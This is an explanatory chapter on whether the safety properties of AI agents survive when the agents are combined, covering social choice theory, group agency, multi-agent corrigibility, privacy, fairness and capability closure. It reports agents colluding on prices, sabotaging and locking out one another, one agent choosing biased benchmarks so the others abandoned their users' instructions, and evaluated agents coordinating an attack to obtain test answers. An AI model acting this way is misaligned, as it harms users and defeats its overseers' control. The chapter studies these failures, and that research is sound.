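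Anthropic ran markets of three to eight agents with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also match under perfect competition, at a price close to cost. The explicit agreements are much stronger evidence. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), in February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs also observed Claude Opus 4.6 proposing common prices to its rivals in a simulated vending business.

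### Incompatible instructions in one codebase

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks. Each had to translate the same shared program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. In four-hour runs with every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, and in many runs one agent locked the others out.

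The instructions made conflict unavoidable because one program could not be moved to three languages at once. Over 120 runs per model, agents on Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of cases, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The Mythos models often locked other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not always make agents more peaceful.

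The experiment varied the model but not the rules, so it does not measure how much a shared plan or a designated owner of the code would have helped. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared changing the rules with changing the model in other simulated groups. Better rules helped when they fixed the way a group gathered and used shared information. They lost their advantage when the information was uninformative or impossible to check, or when a stronger model could do the same work directly.

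Some of the Mythos 5 agents agreed among themselves to compare how well the program ran in each programming language and keep the best version. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result. The agreement ended the sabotage, but it also led those two agents to abandon their users' instructions.

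## Whether a group of coherent agents has coherent goals

The sellers and drivers in the previous section each had one consistent aim. People often describe such groups as if they had one too, for example by saying that a team "prefers" a plan. An agent's preferences are coherent if they never form a cycle, and its beliefs are coherent if they never contradict one another. A group's preferences and beliefs can both be incoherent even when every member's are coherent, depending on how the group combines its members' views.

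### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three coding agents must decide whether to patch a faulty program, rewrite it or replace it with another product. Each agent ranks the three options consistently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Patch | Rewrite | Replace |
| Agent 2 | Rewrite | Replace | Patch |
| Agent 3 | Replace | Patch | Rewrite |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer patching to rewriting, agents 1 and 2 prefer rewriting to replacing, and agents 2 and 3 prefer replacing to patching. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, but together the majority preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this Condorcet's paradox.

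If the system first compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome. A system that kept reopening the question could go from patching to replacing to rewriting and back to patching, using up resources on each change.

If each of the three agents were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others, a circle would appear in one case out of 18. With very many agents, it would appear in about 9 percent of cases. Copies of one model tend to rank options alike, which makes their votes less informative but should also make circles rarer.

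### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns procedures that turn the rankings of two or more agents into a group ranking of three or more options. No such procedure can meet all of these conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain:** It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. **Coherence:** The group ranking covers all the options and contains no circles.
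3. **Unanimity:** If every agent prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
5. **No dictator:** There is no agent whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others prefer.

Any real system must therefore give up at least one condition.

| How the system decides | Condition it gives up |
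|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair of options | Coherence |
| Points for each place in a ranking | Independence |
| One agent makes the final decision | No dictator |
| Only agents with sufficiently similar rankings take part | Unrestricted domain |

For an example of the second row, suppose each agent gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. Three agents rank patch, rewrite, replace, and two rank rewrite, replace, patch. Rewriting beats patching by 7 points to 6. If those two agents now move patching above replacing, patching wins by 8 to 7, although every agent still ranks patching and rewriting in the same order as before.

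Many agent systems use the third method, in which the agent that assigns work to the others, called the orchestrator, also makes the final decision. It may change its ranking of the options after reading the other agents' reports. The system's decisions are as coherent as the orchestrator's and inherit its biases. The other agents' preferences matter only as far as they influence the orchestrator.

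### Consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Judgments can fail to combine in a similar way. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
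|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The court finds the defendant not liable if it votes only on the conclusion, but liable if it votes on each premise and derives the conclusion.

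The choice between these procedures can reverse a system's tendency. Suppose a panel of AI reviewers approves a code change only if the change is both correct and secure. Each reviewer judges a change correct 60 percent of the time and secure 60 percent of the time, and all these judgments are independent, so a single reviewer approves 36 percent of changes.

| Number of reviewers | Approved by a vote on the conclusion | Approved by separate votes on the premises |
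|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% |
| 101 | Less than 1% | 96% |

The same large panel of reviewers approves almost nothing under one procedure and almost everything under the other. Voting on the premises can even produce a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

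List and Pettit's theorem generalises the problem. It applies to groups of two or more that judge at least two separate statements, the combined statement that both are true, and the denial of that combined statement. Each member has an opinion on everything, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its other judgments. No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments have the same qualities while meeting three conditions:

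1. **Universal domain:** The procedure accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments.
2. **Anonymity:** The result does not depend on which member holds which set of judgments.
3. **Systematicity:** The group's judgment on each statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

A system whose orchestrator decides gives up anonymity. One that votes on premises gives up systematicity, since it ignores the members' votes on the conclusion. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows how to keep both conditions by restricting the domain. Suppose an odd number of agents can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the agent in the middle, so it is as consistent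 as that agent.

List and Pettit point out that a group also faces this problem when related questions arise months apart. An AI system that records its decisions and treats them as settled faces it too. If the court above first settles that there was a contract and a breach, it must later find the defendant liable. If it first settles that there was a contract but no liability, it must later deny the breach. The same judges can commit the court to different views, depending on which question comes up first.

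### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which leave out how strongly each agent prefers one option to another. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi obtained a more positive result by including this information. His result applies to agents whose preferences over gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Such an agent ranks gambles as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and preferred the gamble with the higher average utility.

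Harsanyi assumed that the group's own preferences satisfy the same axioms and that the group respects unanimity, so that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \cdots + w_nu_n(x) + c$$

Two gambles that give every member the same expected utility must have the same value for the group, by unanimity, so the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. The axioms also imply that a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, both for the group and for each member. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve such averages. If the group also adopts every unanimous preference, the weights can all be zero or positive.

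Suppose the three coding agents have these utilities, which match their earlier rankings.

| | Patch | Rewrite | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Equal-weight sum** | **16** | **19** | **15** |

The sum ranks rewriting first, patching second and replacing third, without a cycle. But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. If agent 3 counted double, the sums would be 22, 19 and 25, and replacing would rank first. Each agent's utility scale is also arbitrary, so a developer who adds up scores from different models is choosing weights, even if the formula seems to treat all models equally.

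By the theorem, a group that meets Harsanyi's conditions cannot care whether something happens if none of its members care. But it can still make a choice that no member would make alone. Suppose one agent gives three plans utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and another gives them 0, 6 and 10. A group that weights the two agents equally chooses the second plan, which has the highest total.

Many groups do not meet the theorem's conditions. The sellers in the prisoner's dilemma both charge the low price, although each would prefer that they both charge the high one. Their market does not meet the unanimity condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

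### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities of outcomes as given, so the group and its members all use the same probabilities. When members disagree about probabilities, respecting unanimity can be a mistake. Suppose two agents must decide whether to install an update that will make a service either faster but more expensive, or cheaper but slower. Agent 1 cares mostly about speed and agent 2 mostly about cost.

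| Effect of the update | Utility for agent 1 | Utility for agent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster but more expensive | +9 | −11 | −2 |
| Cheaper but slower | −11 | +9 | −2 |

Agent 1 is 80 percent sure that the update will make the service faster, so it expects a gain of 5. Agent 2 is 80 percent sure that the update will make the service cheaper, so it also expects a gain of 5. Both vote for the update, but at least one of them is badly wrong about its effects, and their gains and losses add up to a net loss whichever effect occurs. A group that weighted both agents equally and held a single set of beliefs would therefore reject the update, whatever those beliefs were.

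Philosophers call this spurious unanimity. Later theorems show that when members differ in both beliefs and values, a group with coherent beliefs and values of its own generally cannot respect every unanimous preference unless it adopts one member's view.

Agents can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence before they vote on a plan. In the example, sharing evidence might show both agents that the update will probably make the service faster, in which case agent 2 would oppose the update. Agents that run on the same model can still hold different beliefs about a plan's results if they have read different documents.

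### When a group counts as an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises the requirements as states that represent the world, states that motivate action, and the capacity to process both. The discursive dilemma helps explain why the members need not share the group's beliefs or desires. A group that keeps its judgments consistent must sometimes overrule a majority of its members, or even all of them, as in the pay example.

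Jørgensen and colleagues propose treating a group as an agent if a simpler model, with one decision-maker pursuing one goal, correctly predicts what the group will do. The prediction must also hold after someone changes the circumstances, such as the rewards on offer. This test does not depend on the group's internal states.

Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. The critic tries to accurately predict the reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither has the actual reward as its goal.

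Suppose there are two possible states, good and bad, which bring a reward with probability 0.9 and 0.1. Action A leads to the good state 20 percent of the time and action B 70 percent of the time. An accurate critic predicts:

- **Action A:** 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- **Action B:** 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor chooses B, as a single agent that wanted the reward would. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair's choices match the single agent's for any probabilities, so the pair counts as one agent whose goal is the reward.

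The system's goal of getting reward is not the weighted sum of its components' goals that Harsanyi's theorem would require. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.5, its error is the same size whether the reward turns out to be 0 or 1, and the actor's goal depends only on the prediction. Both components are then indifferent between the two rewards, but the system as a whole pursues the higher one. The theorem does not apply because it assumes that a group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Engineers designed the two components to produce the system's goal.

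Agents can share a goal without forming a collective agent. In another of Jørgensen's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep choosing 0. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both.

A group can also pass the test to a degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When countries chose the level with the highest total utility for their citizens, the prediction error was 95 percent smaller than if they had assumed that nothing would change. It was 89 percent smaller when countries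 chose the median vote, but 9 percent larger when each country let a randomly selected citizen decide. Each citizen had coherent preferences, but the country's goal depended on who was selected.

### Whether group goals are more than a description

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of AI agents could develop dangerous goals that no member has. The paper calls this emergent agency and compares it to a termite colony, which reliably builds a mound even though it makes little sense to say that a single termite has that aim. In its hypothetical AI example, moderation bots on a social network gradually shift users' political views, even though each bot only increases engagement or filters unwanted content.

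They describe the idea as speculative. They knew of simple robots that build structures without central coordination, but knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models. The moderation case is also ambiguous, because the political shift could be a side effect of engagement. One test would be to block the way the bots shift opinion without affecting engagement. If the group were pursuing the political change, it should find another way to cause it.

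A possible real case occurred in 2026. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through a hidden message board and called themselves a "swarm". Anderson considers whether contact with the swarm made each agent behave worse, or whether the swarm was itself an agent and less aligned than its members. The public evidence can be explained without a new group goal, because the swarm kept trying to obtain the answers to the evaluation, and agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

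A sceptic can object that group goals are only a convenient description. Hammond and colleagues partly accept this, since they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing goals to a system only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Such a description may fit a group even when none of its members has the goal. The drivers in the previous section respond to a new road or a toll as a single agent minimising the potential would, although none of them cares about the potential and most have never heard of it.

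Jørgensen and colleagues exclude the emptiest descriptions. Any object can count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, but this description rules out no behaviour. They therefore require an agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances. They also prove that if no member would change its strategy when circumstances change, the group is not an agent in this sense. (The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decisions depend.)

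A description that predicts how a group of agents will respond to new obstacles is useful for safety, even though the sceptic is right that a successful prediction does not show that the group has experiences or deserves blame. If the other agents take over a removed agent's work, a developer who expected the removal to stop the behaviour will be wrong. To find out how to stop it, the developer still needs to know how the individual agents influence one another.

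### Corrigibility in groups

An agent is corrigible if it is willing to accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge of it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible.

Their model extends one that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent can carry out an action, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The action has the same value *u* for both of them, and switching off has value zero. Only the human knows *u*. Suppose the agent thinks that *u* is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting then has an expected value of 2. A human who always decides correctly will block the action when it is harmful, so waiting has an expected value of 6 and the agent waits.

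Real people make mistakes, so the model has the human approve the action with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a higher *β* means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Agrawal and colleagues prove that it is willing to wait exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An uncertain agent waits because the human's knowledge is valuable to it. A confident agent acts if it expects a benefit and switches itself off if it expects harm.

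In the two-agent version, the agents answer to the same human, know each other's beliefs, and choose at the same time without communicating. All parties receive the same payoff, although the agents may expect different ones. An agent is individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when the other agent is off. The group is corrigible if both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium without random choices, each agent likes waiting at least as much as its other options.

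In the counterexample, two agents each control one advertising campaign. An agent that acts launches its campaign without giving the human a chance to stop it. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*u*<sub>2</sub>. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a variance of 1, and *β* is 1. Each cell gives agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's.

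| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so both are individually corrigible. But if both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, which raises its expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to act. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents expect to do worse there than if both had waited.

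Agrawal and colleagues explain that an agent that waits gives the human the option of running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to be harmful. Once agent 2 acts, agent 1's decision only affects whether its own campaign also runs, which changes the total by 0.4(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>). Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. Under the threshold formula, it would wait only if the expected value were 0.16 or less, so it acts. When agent 2 is off, the expected value is 0.48 and the limit is 0.5, so agent 1 waits. Agent 2's action reduces agent 1's uncertainty much more than its expected gain.

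The margins in the table are small, but the problem does not depend on them. If each agent expects its own campaign to be worth *m* and the other's to be worth −*m*, then by the same formula it is an equilibrium for both to act whenever *m* is above 0.3. The agents remain individually corrigible for *m* up to 0.5.

The conflict in this example comes from different beliefs, as with the software update. If agent 2 shared agent 1's beliefs, agent 1's payoffs in the table would apply to both. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 would wait and agent 2 would switch itself off, so neither would bypass the human. The formal definition would still count this group as incorrigible, because agent 2 prefers switching itself off to waiting.

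Corrigibility does carry over if the joint value is *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>, because the other agent's campaign then adds the same amount whatever an agent does and so cannot change the agent's preference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each agent is. They call the result "knife-edge" because small departures from a simple sum can break it. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, for example, an agent that expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4 will no longer wait once the other acts, because 0.55 exceeds the limit of 0.5. But an agent that expects 0.2 will still wait, so agents well inside the limit can tolerate some interaction.

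An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example in which the outcome depends on what the agents expect of each other. Two countries' cyber-defence systems receive 6 each if both wait for approval and 3 each if both act. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the other receives 2. There are two equilibria, one in which both systems wait and one in which both act. Under the definition, the pair is incorrigible because the second equilibrium exists, even though the systems might never reach it.

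These mathematical results concern idealised agents and do not show how often groups of language models would behave this way. The single-agent result is also sensitive to its assumptions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* finds that, in a related model, small changes such as attaching a penalty to human feedback can produce an agent that no longer defers. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), an agent defending against an attacker typically becomes more willing to ask a human as it grows less certain which game it is playing, but it never asks if it expects the human to choose the worse option.

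Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that joint values are close to a simple sum, or rewarding agents for coordinating on waiting. A developer could also remove the option to act without approval, for example with software that holds every campaign until the human responds. Neither agent could then launch early, whatever it preferred. Like the budget rule in Gode and Sunder's market, this restriction would belong to the system rather than to its agents, so testing the agents alone would not reveal it.

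## Guarantees: which properties provably survive combination

When the value of several actions taken together is the sum of their individual values, a group of agents is corrigible exactly when each agent is. Where this theorem applies, a developer can test the agents for corrigibility one at a time and need not test the group. Similar theorems exist for a few other properties, but counterexamples show that some properties do not always survive combination.

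Let *C*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*) be the system that a method of combination *C* builds from *n* components. A property *P* is compositional under *C* if, for every choice of components,

$$P(x_1)\ \text{and}\ \dots\ \text{and}\ P(x_n)\ \Rightarrow\ P(C(x_1,\dots,x_n))$$

A guarantee that a property survives combination must hold for every choice of components, so one counterexample refutes it, and no number of successful experiments can prove it. Whether a property survives also depends on how the components are combined. If every reviewer leans towards approving requests, a system that picks one reviewer at random will too, but a system that requires them all to agree may not.

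When parts are combined, some guarantees survive as long as certain conditions hold, some weaken by an amount that a developer can calculate in advance, and others can disappear.

### Privacy losses add up

A useful privacy guarantee must cover several releases of data together. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows this with the example of an employer that pays for its employees' healthcare and can see how many of them are currently receiving cancer treatment. The number alone reveals nothing about any particular person, but if it rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is being treated for cancer.

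Differential privacy is such a guarantee. An analysis achieves it by adding random noise to its results, so that no single person's data affects them much. Formally, an analysis *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two databases *x* and *x′* that differ in one person's record and any set *Z* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in Z] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in Z]$$

A smaller *ε* means more privacy. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain employee has cancer. If *ε* is 0.1, the published result can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent.

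Suppose analysts run *k* such analyses, each with its own independent noise. The probability of a particular series of results is the product of *k* probabilities. Changing one record multiplies each of them by at most *e<sup>ε</sup>*, so it multiplies the product by at most *e<sup>kε</sup>*. Together, the analyses are therefore *kε*-differentially private. Ten analyses with an *ε* of 0.1 can raise the observer's estimate to at most 73 percent.

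Designers treat the total *ε* as a budget. If ten analyses must stay within a total of 1, each can have an *ε* of 0.1. Giving one analysis a larger share makes it more accurate but makes the others less accurate.

Steinke shows that the sum *kε* is sometimes exact. In the worst case, one person's record raises all *k* published counts by one, and all *k* noise values are positive. With ten counts, the noise values are all positive about once in a thousand times. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that if designers accept a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of *k*. For 10,000 analyses with an *ε* of 0.001, the simple sum is 10, which gives almost no protection. The standard square-root bound is about 0.54, with a failure probability of one in a million. Researchers are still refining these bounds, for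 example in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026).

Differential privacy combines well because its definition covers the worst case. The guarantee holds for every database and every result, whatever else the observer knows, so separate analysts do not need to coordinate. A later module in a pipeline cannot weaken the guarantee by processing the results further, unless it goes back to the original data. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used the method successfully.

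Upper limits on error rates add up in the same way, whether or not the errors are independent. For the fifty message filters with error rates of 1 percent, the combined limit is 50 percent.

### Fair classifiers in an unfair system

Fairness is less reliable. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied systems of classifiers, which are programs that accept or reject people for some purpose. They mainly used a definition called individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. For each task, a number *D*(*u*, *v*) between 0 and 1 expresses how much two people *u* and *v* differ in ways that matter for that task. A classifier that accepts them with probabilities *p<sub>u</sub>* and *p<sub>v</sub>* is fair if, for every pair of people,

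$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v)$$

Suppose a website has room for one ad. Classifier A selects people for a household goods ad, and classifier B selects people for a job ad. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so their difference for B's task is 0. Their difference for A's task is 0.6 because Ana is much more likely to want household goods. The household advertiser pays more, so its ad appears whenever both classifiers select the same person.

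| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A selects this person | 80% | 20% |
| B selects this person | 50% | 50% |
| The job ad appears | 10% | 40% |

Both classifiers are fair for their own tasks. But the job ad reaches Ana only when A does not select her, so her probability of seeing it is (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1. Ben's is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. Ben is four times as likely to see the job ad, although the two are equally qualified.

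Dwork and Ilvento prove that this problem is general. For any two tasks on which some people differ partly but not completely, and any rule for choosing between the ads, some pair of fair classifiers forms an unfair system. The theorem does not imply that every fair pair does so, but it can happen under ordinary conditions. If A has priority and treats two people differently, and B gives both the same chance above zero, the job ad will reach them at different rates. Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which a job ad meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed strongly for some groups' attention.

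The unfairness is limited, because for B's task the difference between two people cannot exceed the sum of the differences that the two tasks allow, which is 0.6 for Ana and Ben. But this limit depends on A's task, for which large differences may be legitimate. Dwork and Ilvento point out that a difference that is acceptable for one task can be disastrous for another. For example, if A always selected Ana and never Ben, the job ad would reach Ben half the time but never reach Ana.

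Adding more classifiers can also make a system less fair and then fairer again. Suppose one student has a 50 percent chance of admission at every college, another has a 10 percent chance, and fairness allows a gap of at most 40 percentage points. If both apply to three colleges that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 88 and 27 percent, a gap of about 60 points. With nine colleges, the chances are almost 100 and 61 percent, and the gap is back below 40 points. Worst-case privacy loss, by contrast, never shrinks as analyses accumulate.

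#### A repair and its cost

Dwork and Ilvento's repair is to choose the task at random before looking at the person, then run only that task's classifier. If the website flips a fair coin for each visitor, the job ad reaches both Ana and Ben 25 percent of the time. The household ad reaches Ana 40 percent of the time and Ben 10 percent, a difference of 0.3, which is within the permitted 0.6. Individual fairness is compositional under this method for any number of tasks and any fair classifiers, and the classifiers' developers need not cooperate.

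The drawback of the coin is that it leaves the space empty more often. Ana sees an ad 65 percent of the time and Ben 35 percent, compared with 90 and 60 percent when A has priority.

Less careful repairs can hide the problem. Suppose the job advertiser notices that its ad reaches too few women and starts bidding more for all women. It will reach more women overall, but the household advertiser may still outbid it for new mothers. Men and women then see the job ad equally often on average, even though new mothers hardly see it.

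#### Unfair parts in a fair system

Combination can also cancel a component's unfairness. Suppose B selects Ana 50 percent of the time and Ben only 12.5 percent, which is unfair because they are equally qualified. If A keeps its priority, the job ad reaches Ana with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, so the system treats them equally for B's task.

Dwork and Ilvento give a general procedure for this. Suppose Ana is available to B 20 percent of the time and Ben 80 percent. If B ignores Ben on three-quarters of the occasions when he is available, it considers both equally often. An auditor who tested B alone would wrongly conclude that B is unfair to Ben. However, B must know how A behaves, and if A changes or leaves the system, the correction becomes unfair to Ben.

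### Two safe agents and a forbidden capability

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a comparable result about what agents are able to do. In Spera's model, a system has a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together produce others. The closure of a set is everything that the system can eventually reach from it. To calculate the closure:

1. Start with the capabilities that the system has.
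2. Find every rule whose requirements are all in the set, and add what those rules produce.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears.

A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can send messages outside the company. Under a single rule, a system with both capabilities can also leak customer records, which is a forbidden capability.

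| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | Read records | Yes |
| Send messages | Send messages | Yes |
| Read records, send messages | Read records, send messages, leak records | No |

Each agent's set of capabilities is safe, but the union of these sets is not. This counterexample is enough to prove that safety, in this sense, is not compositional when agents pool their capabilities.

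The counterexample depends on a rule with at least two requirements. If every rule had only one, one of the two agents could already reach anything they could reach together, and safety would be compositional. If the whole is safe, its parts are always safe, because removing capabilities never adds anything to the closure. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves the same one-way relation for skills, the add-on abilities developers give to agents. If a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe, but safe skills can form an unsafe combination.

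Software engineers have long known that program changes that work separately can cause faults together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes a similar problem in language-model agents. Text from an untrusted source may contain hidden instructions, which do much more damage if the agent that reads them also has powerful tools. Researchers have also shown that people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone.

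Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have known since the 1970s that rules with several requirements behave this way, and security experts have studied attackers who combine harmless permissions for decades. Spera claims the result matters for AI agents because it means checking components separately cannot guarantee a safe system.

That conclusion is right for checks that look only at individual components. But someone who has a list of every agent's capabilities and all the rules can pool the lists and calculate the closure quickly, without running the agents together. Knowing all the rules is difficult because nobody has a complete list of what a language model could do with a new tool.

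To find out how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of agents using tools, taken from two benchmarks published in 2023. In 42.6 percent of them, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. An automated procedure did much of the labelling, although two people checked a tenth of the records. Spera has not yet completed a planned replication on two other benchmarks. The figure is also weak evidence of danger, because most joint requirements are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and the method has a provisional patent, so Spera may have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary component tests are insufficient.

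The theorem concerns which capabilities a system can reach, not how it tends to behave. Two agents that could leak records together may never do it, so a tester has to observe them to learn how often they would. But if the forbidden capability is outside the closure and the list of rules is complete, the agents' tendencies don't matter for that harm.

### Guarantees that depend on the surroundings

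Many guarantees hold only under certain conditions. In assume–guarantee reasoning, engineers write these conditions into a contract for each component, which consists of an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee of what the component will do if the assumption is true. To prove a property of the system, they show that each assumption follows from the other components' guarantees or from known facts about the outside world.

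*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds and relies on a policy service for authorisation. Suppose the policy service has a contract of its own.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Policy service | The customer database is correct | Every authorisation states the right limit |
| Refund agent | Every authorisation states the right limit | No refund exceeds the right limit |

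The first component's guarantee is the same as the second component's assumption, so the contracts fit together. No refund exceeds the right limit as long as the database is correct. If it is wrong, the system may pay out too much even though both components satisfy their contracts, and retesting either one would find no fault.

When contracts depend on each other, every part can keep its contract while the system as a whole fails. Suppose two agents share a bank account, and each guarantees not to overspend as long as the other does not. If both overspend at once, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false. Engineers avoid this by making each guarantee depend only on what the other agent did earlier. If each agent guarantees not to overspend today as long as the other has not overspent before today, then neither overspends on the first day, so neither overspends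 on the second day or any later one.

An isolation test is like a contract that assumes no other component acts on the one being tested. In the naming game, this assumption became false after the first meeting.

The method works well for ordinary program code, because a programming language defines exactly what each instruction does. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system that checks large programs one function at a time. Language-model agents propose a contract for each function, and a conventional solver checks whether the code satisfies it, within fixed limits on how far it follows the program. BMC-Agent found faults in real device drivers that were too large for the solver to check as a whole. A mistake in a proposed contract does not make the solver's results about the code wrong, but a poor contract may leave out something important.

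### Why contracts are hard to write for language models

A language model's behaviour comes from training, so its developer can sample that behaviour but cannot write a specification that covers every possible input. Even the desired behaviour is often hard to state precisely. "Refund customers who deserve it" is harder to define than "no refund exceeds the limit", and anyone who wants to prove that a team of aligned agents is aligned has the same difficulty defining "aligned".

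Having models write the specifications does not solve this yet. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, even a valid proof establishes something other than the intended property.

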